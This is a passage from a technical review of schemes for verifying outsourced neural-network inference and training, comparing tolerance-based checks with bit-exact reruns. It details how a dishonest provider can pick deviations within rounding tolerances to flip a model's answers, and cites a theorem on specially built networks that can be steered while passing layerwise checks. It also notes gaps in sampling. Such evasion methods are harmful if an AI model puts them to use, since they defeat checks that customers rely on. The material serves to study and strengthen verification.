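A provider who chooses the deviations gains a larger advantage over random error as the number of values grows. A's lead over B is a weighted sum of thousands of last-layer activations. Suppose there are 4,096 of them, every weight is 1 or −1, and each activation moves by 0.001. If the signs of these changes are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the lead typically changes by about 0.064 (0.001 × √4,096). If the provider picks the signs so that every contribution reduces the lead, it falls by about 4.1 (0.001 × 4,096).

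Random changes would reverse a lead of 0.5 less than once in a hundred trillion runs, because that would take a change about eight times the typical size. The chosen change reverses it easily. A checker could therefore compare honest machines for years without seeing a deviation like the provider's, and conclude that deviations of this size are harmless. Deliberate drift in training outgrows rounding noise for the same reason.

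Real weights aren't all the same size, and a change in an early layer has to pass through many later operators before it reaches the logits. Experiments are needed to measure how much a chosen deviation affects the logits in practice.

### TAO's stress test

Yao and colleagues simulated a provider who knows the model, the input, the thresholds and the rules of the dispute game. The provider can alter activations anywhere in the network but can't change the weights or the graph, because TAO's commitments cover them. They then ran a search for alterations that would make the model score a particular alternative answer above the original while keeping every operator within its limit.

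All three models ran in FP32. BERT-large classified texts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. ResNet-152 classified photographs, and Qwen3-8B read the first tenth of a web text and predicted the next token. For each input, the team sorted the alternative answers by how far they trailed the model's own choice, divided them into five groups and drew one target at random from each. This gave 1,250 attempts per model under the measured thresholds and 2,500 under the rounding bounds.

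The table shows the success rate in whichever of the five groups had the highest.

| Limit at each operator | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest errors measured in calibration | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three times those errors | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Half the probabilistic rounding bound | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Probabilistic rounding bound | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Deterministic rounding bound | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |

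Across all five groups, 38 of the 2,500 attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded under the probabilistic bound. Under the deterministic bound, about 9% succeeded on Qwen3-8B and 31% on BERT-large. The deterministic bound is so permissive because it allows for every rounding error going in the worst direction, and a deliberate deviation can go in that direction.

Halving the probabilistic bound on Qwen3-8B still let 12 attempts succeed and reduced the average effect of the failed ones by only about a fifth, so the provider's influence doesn't shrink in proportion to the bound. In TAO, a committee then applies the measured thresholds, so the system doesn't rely on these bounds alone.

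#### What the zeros cover

Zero successes in 1,250 attempts implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate below about 0.24% for this search and targets drawn this way. The search stopped when progress stalled, so a better one might succeed more often.

The choice of targets matters more. In the failed attempts on Qwen3-8B, even the targets in the nearest group trailed the model's choice by about 18 logits on average, making them tens of millions of times less likely. A gap this large is expected when targets are drawn at random, because the model has about 150,000 tokens and very few are serious candidates at any given point. A provider who wanted to alter an answer without making it absurd would pick a token close in likelihood to the model's first choice.

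The failed attempts still reduced the model's lead on Qwen3-8B, by an average of about 0.8 logits at the measured maxima and 2.1 at three times the maxima. The larger figure is the relevant one because the thresholds that TAO commits to already include the factor of three. A model that gives "approve" a probability of 70% and "reject" 30% has a lead of only 0.85 logits, which a reduction of 2.1 would reverse. Typical FP32 rounding can reverse only leads below about 0.00002.

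Yao and colleagues didn't test close competitors, so the claim that a provider could reverse a lead like this one is an extrapolation. The reduction was slightly smaller for nearer targets (0.77 logits in the nearest group and 0.87 in the farthest, at the measured maxima). It might be smaller still for closely competing tokens, because they often respond similarly to a change in the activations. But it would have to be thousands of times smaller to match the effect of honest rounding.

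They also cite the flat error profiles, in which differences between GPUs stay level from the first operator to the last, as evidence that an attacker can do little to change the answer. Those profiles show that rounding errors don't build up with depth, but they don't measure chosen deviations. Chosen deviations do seem to build up, since changes of a few hundred-thousandths produced an average shift of two logits.

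### Low precision leaves more room

In AFTune, Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest deviation that changes a model's answer, rather than fixing a limit and counting successes. They then compared that deviation with the error of an honest recheck.

AFTune checks inference the same way as training, but has no gradients or weight updates to record. On the two language models, recording added 4–15% to response time, and a check took 6–27 seconds. Larger blocks meant less recording but a larger honest error, because the recomputation ran through more layers.

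In BF16, the smallest deviations that could change the answer were within or near the range of honest error for many combinations of model and block size. If honest errors reach 2% and a 1% deviation can change the answer, any threshold above 1% accepts that deviation and any threshold below 2% rejects some honest work, so a threshold between 1% and 2% does both.

FP32 cut the honest error by three to four orders of magnitude, while the smallest harmful deviations stayed well above it in every configuration. With a thousandfold reduction, the honest error in the example would fall to 0.002%, and a threshold of 0.01% would separate it from the harmful deviation. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend FP32 as the minimum precision for checking inference. FP64, which uses 64 bits, gave more separation than necessary. BF16 did better in their tests on training weights, because the changes needed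 there were much larger than the honest error.

*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) reports a similar effect of precision on single matrix products. On one H200 GPU, the largest error that could go undetected in a product was 0.1% of the output in FP16 and 0.5% in FP8. A dishonest machine can hide an error as large as the tolerance that honest machines need, and lower-precision arithmetic increases that tolerance.

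Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spots of Detection*, studied text generation by a model shared among several parties. They found that deliberately chosen deviations within normal hardware variation disrupted the generated text and were often not traced to the party responsible. Random deviations of the same size had little effect.

### Networks that a provider can steer

Zamir (2026), in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*, proves that no general property of neural networks makes small deviations safe, a question that experiments on a few models leave open. For any network of a simple layered type, there is a second network that gives exactly the same answers when every step is exact. A provider running the second network can steer its output to any value within a preset range while keeping every layer within its tolerance.

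The proof applies to checks that compare each layer's output with what the layer should produce from the provider's own previous output, such as checks restarted from committed activations. With zero tolerance, only one sequence of results passes. Any positive tolerance lets the provider choose among many sequences, and in the second network that choice can change the answer.

The second network has to be built specially, so the theorem doesn't show that a provider could steer Llama or Qwen in this way. If a customer picks a well-known model and the commitment contains the hash of its published weights, the provider can't substitute the steerable version. The danger arises when the provider, or someone working with it, also made the model. Testing wouldn't reveal the steerable version then, because both networks score the same on every benchmark. Inspecting the size of the weights wouldn't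 necessarily reveal it either. In Zamir's example, with 20 layers and a tolerance of 0.001, the added weights are of ordinary size. He argues that designers of checking schemes shouldn't assume that a network was built innocently just because it passed an audit.

*Seal, Then Sample* applies this result to its own proofs. Their normalisation steps accept a range of values, and the paper leaves open whether every value in that range leads to the same tokens. Proving every chunk of the computation wouldn't settle the question, since each chunk could be correct within its range.

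### Why the findings differ

The experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. In FP32, the only format TAO tested, both TAO and AFTune found that measured honest errors were too small to hide the deviations their searches needed. AFTune's overlap appeared in BF16, the format many providers would use to serve a model.

They also defined success differently. In one version of Jin and colleagues' search, any change of answer counted, so switching to the model's second choice was enough. TAO's provider had to reach a randomly drawn target, which on Qwen3-8B was usually out of reach. Changing the answer at all is an easier goal, so smaller deviations are enough to achieve it.

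The limits also measure deviations differently. AFTune uses one relative error for a whole list of activations. A list of 4,096 activations with values around 1 has a Euclidean norm of about 64, so a relative error of 1% permits a deviation with a norm of about 0.64. The provider could move every activation by 0.01 or move a single activation by 0.64. TAO's percentile profile limits the largest error as well as the typical one, which rules out the single large change if honest errors are never that concentrated.

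Finally, a limit only constrains the numbers that are compared. Baser and colleagues list what their scheme leaves unchecked: entries and layers that the checker didn't sample, deviations within the tolerance, and the correctness of a layer's committed inputs unless the checker also samples the step that produced them. A provider who wants to change a single answer may not need to stay within any tolerance if the checker is unlikely to look at that answer. TAO has the strictest coverage of these tests because its measured thresholds cover every operator the dispute game might reach. However, Zamir's theorem also assumes full coverage, and the steering still passes.

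### Proposed remedies

Moving from BF16 to FP32 has the clearest experimental support. Jin and colleagues correctly say that standard GPUs already support FP32, but they leave out that the change roughly doubles the provider's memory use and running time. The provider has to compute in FP32 too, because a BF16 run would fail a check tight enough to be useful. Customers of an ordinary chat service may prefer the cheaper BF16 answer, but a bank that outsources credit decisions might reasonably pay more for FP32.

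Yao and colleagues argue that finding a successful targeted deviation costs far more than the job pays, so the provider loses money. But this counts only the fee as income. If a job pays 1 and the search costs 100, cheating is still worthwhile for anyone who gains more than 100 from the altered answer. A single insurance decision can be worth thousands of times the price of the inference behind it. Raising the fine doesn't help, because a deviation that passes the check is never fined. The cost estimate also relies on the stress test, which mostly used targets that no sensible provider would choose.

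Time pressure is a further obstacle, because a provider has to search for a harmful deviation while the customer waits. Jin and colleagues doubt that the search could usually finish in time, but they call this a practical mitigation, not a guarantee. Time pressure protects a live conversation better than a batch of documents due back the next morning.

#### Tie-break rules

TAO's tie-break rule takes some choices away from the provider by fixing which token is picked when several are within an agreed margin. Yao and colleagues suggest breaking ties by alphabetical order or by a selection seeded with public data. The rule is meant to make honest runs pick the same token when the logits are close, but they can still disagree when one token's lead is about as large as the margin.

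To protect against a deliberate deviation, the margin would have to be about as large as the shift the provider can cause. If the margin is 0.01, a provider who can move a lead by 0.8 can still reverse any lead between 0.01 and 0.8. If the margin is 2, alphabetical order would often make the model output a token seven times less likely than its top token. Even then, the provider could push a lead of 2.1 below the margin, so that the alphabetical rule applies.

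#### A limit on the final output

A checker could also rerun the whole computation and set a tight limit on how far the final logits may differ. If honest FP32 runs differ by about 0.00001 at the output, a limit of 0.001 would be a hundred times the honest difference. That limit would still rule out the two-logit shifts in the stress test. A provider could then change the top token only if its logit led another token's by less than about 0.002, in which case the two tokens are almost equally likely.

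TAO's checker already reruns the model and could detect such a shift. But the dispute game then narrows the disagreement to one operator and finds that it is within that operator's threshold. To enforce the new limit, the committee would have to rerun the whole model. One forward pass per member is acceptable in a rare dispute, but each member would need a machine that can hold the model. An honest provider could also fail if an unusual prompt magnified ordinary rounding errors. In BF16 the limit would have to be much looser, because the last rounding alone can move a logit of 12 by 0.03.

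#### Tracking the error

Zamir concludes that a scheme must either assume the network is stable or explicitly account for how tolerated errors carry from one check to the next. Stability is hard to justify for a deep network because provable bounds on error growth are far too loose. An earlier protocol by Bitan, Goldwasser and colleagues for proofs about approximate arithmetic takes the second approach, and Zamir's theorem doesn't contradict it.

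*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) carries out this accounting for a layered computation. The provider makes a claim about the output, and each round of the proof reduces it to a claim about an earlier stage, until the checker can test the last claim directly against the input. The analysis starts from the largest error the input test can accept and works backward to bound the error each preceding claim could contain without the checker noticing. If the error in the claimed output exceeds its bound, the checker rejects it with high probability, even if the provider adapts its claims during the proof.

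The guarantee weakens with each round, which multiplies the permitted error by a constant and adds a little more. Thirty rounds with a constant of 2 would multiply the error by about a billion. For numbers close to 1, the permitted error would then be around 60 if it started at the FP32 unit roundoff, which would make the guarantee worthless, but only about one ten-millionth if it started at the FP64 unit roundoff.

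## Removing the differences instead of tolerating them

Any threshold wide enough for honest BF16 runs also lets a provider deliberately choose deviations that stay within it, and small deviations can add up during training even at higher precision. The alternative is to make honest reruns identical. The checker can then compare ordinary hashes, and the first difference a dispute game finds is a real error. It is difficult to make two machines produce bit-identical results without slowing them down too much or requiring both parties to own the same equipment.

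### Rounding the differences away

Srivastava and colleagues train in FP64 and round the output of every layer to FP32. FP64 has 29 more mantissa bits than FP32, so a different order of addition usually changes only digits that the rounding discards. But a few values always fall close to the midpoint between two FP32 numbers, and two GPUs can round these in opposite directions. The provider therefore logs its rounding directions, and the checker follows them.

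Suppose the precise results have five decimals and the rounded ones two, so neighbouring rounded values are 0.01 apart.

| Provider's value | Checker's value | Provider rounds to | Checker would round to | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71497 | 0.71503 | 0.71 | 0.72 | down |
| 0.71002 | 0.70998 | 0.71 | 0.71 | ignore |

In the first row the two values are on either side of 0.715. The log entry is "down", so the checker also rounds down and gets 0.71. In the second row both parties get 0.71 anyway, the provider by rounding down and the checker by rounding up. If the entry were "down" here too, the checker would round 0.70998 down to 0.70 and the runs would diverge.

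The provider therefore logs a direction only when its value is more than a threshold τ away from the number it rounds to. With τ = 0.003, it logs a direction for the first value, which is 0.00497 away, and marks the second, which is 0.00002 away, to be ignored. If honest values never differ by more than 0.0001, any τ between 0.0001 and 0.0049 works.

This threshold, τ, determines which roundings the provider records. A badly chosen τ makes honest runs diverge but doesn't widen what the check accepts, because after the checker applies the log, its weights must still have the same hash as the provider's.

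Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuned GPT-2, with 117 million, on three types of GPU (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). Every pairing of provider and checker produced identical weights. They had to replace part of the random number generation, because the same seed could give different numbers on different GPUs when more than 40,960 were generated at a time.

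A ResNet-50 training step took 28 seconds for the provider and 31 for the checker, compared with 24 without rounding or logging. A GPT-2 step took 11 seconds for the provider and 13.5 for the checker, compared with 8. It isn't clear whether the baselines ran in FP64, so the full slowdown from the extra precision may be larger. The compressed log took about 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 20 for GPT-2. At that rate, the 100-epoch ResNet-50 run would produce about 7.5 terabytes. The checker needed only 20 to 25 of the logged directions per step, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

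The log also lets the provider choose which way to round a value near a midpoint. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a minor risk because models trained on different GPUs had weights only 1.1 apart, compared with 133 for models that saw the training examples in a different order, and a customer who accepts any order should accept the smaller difference. But 25 choices per step add up to about two million over the ResNet-50 run, and differences between honestly trained models are a poor guide to what a provider could achieve by choosing deliberately.

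The published correction rule also has a larger gap, because it applies the logged direction without testing how close the checker's own value is to a midpoint. A provider could log "down" for 0.718, and the checker would round to 0.71 although honest rounding gives 0.72. The checker should ignore the log unless its own value is no further from a midpoint than honest runs can differ. This brings back a tolerance, but it is tiny and applies to very few values.

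### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines instead removes the cause of the differences, with kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size. Its matrix multiplication uses one kernel configuration for every shape. Attention is harder because a kernel normally divides a long text evenly among however many cores it uses. It might split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 in one run and five parts of 200 in another. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. It also places new tokens next to the cached ones before adding, so decoding and prefill group the terms identically. A checker can therefore still reproduce the provider's exact bits with one fast prefill pass.

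With these kernels, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were identical, whereas the standard software had produced 80 different ones. Matrix multiplication was about 20% slower. A server running Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests, though Thinking Machines had put little effort into speed.

Later work reports smaller slowdowns on other workloads. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, another program for serving language models. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) reports 25% for reinforcement learning on eight H100s, where the program that generates text and the program that trains on it must compute the same probabilities. Jiang's kernels also give the same bits however the system splits a matrix across GPUs, because they combine the partial sums in a fixed tree.

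In Jiang's system, two programs each hash a description of their kernels and settings, then compare hashes before relying on each other's results. This works when the programs have the same owner, but a dishonest provider could send the right hash and run something else, so a checker would still have to compare results.

Such kernels don't make different GPUs produce the same results. Thinking Machines note that another GPU or PyTorch version may return different numbers, and Jiang lists support for Blackwell, NVIDIA's generation after the H100, as future work.

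#### Verde's reproducible operators

Arun and colleagues built RepOps, a library that fixes the order of floating-point operations across different types of GPU. A fixed order isn't enough for functions such as the exponential, which different GPUs approximate differently. Ortega, Decker and Boneville describe a later packaged version that therefore also uses correctly rounded key functions, and extra precision where needed.

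With RepOps, Verde can run its dispute game on plain hashes, because honest providers and the referee all get the same hash at every operator. Verde doesn't need a calibrated profile or a committee vote.

RepOps slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30%, and inference and training of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by about 60%. Because two providers run every job, the total computation is about 3.2 times that of one ordinary run. *Verde Verification System In Production*, a post by Verde's developer, Gensyn, proposes having one provider do all the training and another rerun a randomly chosen stretch between two checkpoints. This avoids most of the second run but, like other spot checks, can miss fraud confined to a single place.

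### Recording the conditions and repeating them

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute leaves the provider's kernels alone. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, the provider instead records everything that affects the rounding:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format it serves
- how it splits the model across GPUs
- the versions of its software, including any custom kernels
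- the batch size of each forward pass

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it adds one integer per pass. A server that mixes prefill and decoding in one pass must also record each request's phase and length.

Cankaya ran unmodified vLLM and HuggingFace software many times, with models in formats from BF16 down to 4 bits. The results were bit-for-bit identical whenever the conditions matched, except with a kernel for some 4-bit models in which GPU cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The checker's GPU doesn't have to be the same product. An H100 and an H200 gave identical results because their tensor cores share a design, while an A100 differed from both. The text of the other requests in a batch never affected the results, so the checker doesn't need other customers' prompts.

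For checkers without a suitable GPU, Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. It follows the order in which the tensor cores add and looks up functions such as the exponential in tables of the chip's outputs. For Qwen3-4B, it reproduced every BF16 number that four types of GPU produced in the tested blocks, as long as it knew which kernel the GPU had used. On an H100 with a 100-token input, NVIDIA's library chose a proprietary kernel, and the emulator got 38% of the outputs of one matrix multiplication wrong. The emulator doesn't yet handle training or mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the leading models.

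#### What the checker pays

The title's claim about performance holds for the provider, which runs its usual software at its usual speed, but checking is slower. Standard kernels round differently in decoding and prefill, so a checker with the right GPU probably has to replay the answer token by token, at the provider's batch size, instead of using the faster prefill.

Emulation needs no GPU but takes far more processor time. Cankaya concludes that "tens to hundreds of CPUs" are enough for a provider of any size, because the number of samples needed doesn't grow with the number of jobs. The estimates assume a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and a server processor that reaches 60% of its peak speed.

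| Daily sample | Processors stated | At 60% of peak speed | With tenfold emulation overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens | 3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 32,000 sequences of 100,000 tokens | 275 | 457 | about 4,600 |

The stated 275 assumes full peak speed, and the tenfold overhead is the paper's own minimum. "Tens" is therefore right for the small sample, but the large one needs thousands. Even thousands may be too low, because the calculation omits the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. For a model with 4,096 activations per token, this part equals the rest of the computation at about 12,000 tokens.

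The detection rate also depends on how the checker draws its sample. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 sequences have a 96% chance of exposing a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records. Under the budget, the checker draws them as 50 batches of 64. If the provider falsified whole batches, checking 50 batches would catch it only 5% of the time. Taking one sequence from each of 3,200 batches would restore the 96% chance and, in emulation, would need about the same amount of arithmetic.

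### Choosing between exact and tolerant checks

An exact check can settle a dispute with much less evidence than a tolerance-based one. Token-DiFR needs hundreds of tokens to detect 4-bit weights, because a single mismatch might come from rounding. If the checker can reproduce the provider's logits and random numbers exactly, rounding can't explain a mismatch, so one wrong token proves a departure from the specification. An exact check also catches a provider that writes the text with a small model and then runs the promised model over it, as soon as the small model picks a token the promised model would not have picked.

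Exact checks also detect differences that are too small for a distance measurement to separate from noise. When Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100 and measured how far apart the results were, the wrong attention software produced 5 to 10 times the normal difference between the GPUs. A wrong batch size produced 1.03 to 1.08 times that difference, which was indistinguishable from noise. An exact rerun can reveal a wrong batch size, which would matter to an inspector looking for undeclared work on a server.

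The exact bits don't always reveal the batch size, though. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave the same bits, and in prefill the batch size stopped affecting them above about 4,000 tokens. Batch-invariant kernels remove this evidence altogether, so an inspector might prefer ordinary kernels even though their results are harder to reproduce.

An exact check still raises false alarms, but they come from record-keeping errors. A provider that forgets to log a software update fails as completely as one that swapped the model. In Cankaya's tests, moving between two major versions of NVIDIA's software changed the activations by 1–5%. A tolerance might allow for unlogged updates with smaller effects, but a hash comparison fails on any difference.

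Karvonen and colleagues accept that verification is simple when the model, software and GPU are all fixed, since the checker can rerun the job once and test for equality. But they note that real services use custom kernels and several types of GPU, and that customers may want to compare providers with no common implementation. They expect statistical checks to remain necessary in those cases. RepOps and Cankaya's emulator both work across GPU types, which weakens the hardware part of this argument, but the software part still holds. A provider whose speed depends on secret kernels won't give them to a checker, and has little reason to adopt slower public ones unless customers pay for it.

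Exact checking therefore suits cases where one party can dictate the software or where small deviations accumulate. Training is the clearest example, because deviations within the tolerance for each segment can add up to a large total drift. Preparing quantized model files also suits exact checking, because it happens once and speed matters little. Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting made the files identical on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. A targeted edit got past their statistical check, so they propose a protocol that relies on exact reconstruction. However, none of the 198 popular repositories they examined records the build environment.

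Tolerance suits open markets, where customers audit services from outside, and volunteer networks with different kinds of GPUs. It also suits providers that need the full speed of BF16, at least when small changes to an answer do little harm.

A single service could use both tolerance checks and exact reruns. The provider would record its conditions for every job, which adds almost no overhead, and checkers would screen answers with a tolerance. A referee with the right type of GPU would then rerun any disputed answer exactly, which would clear an honest provider that had failed the screening by chance. The referee would also have to rerun a few random undisputed answers, because deviations small enough to pass the screening would otherwise never reach it.
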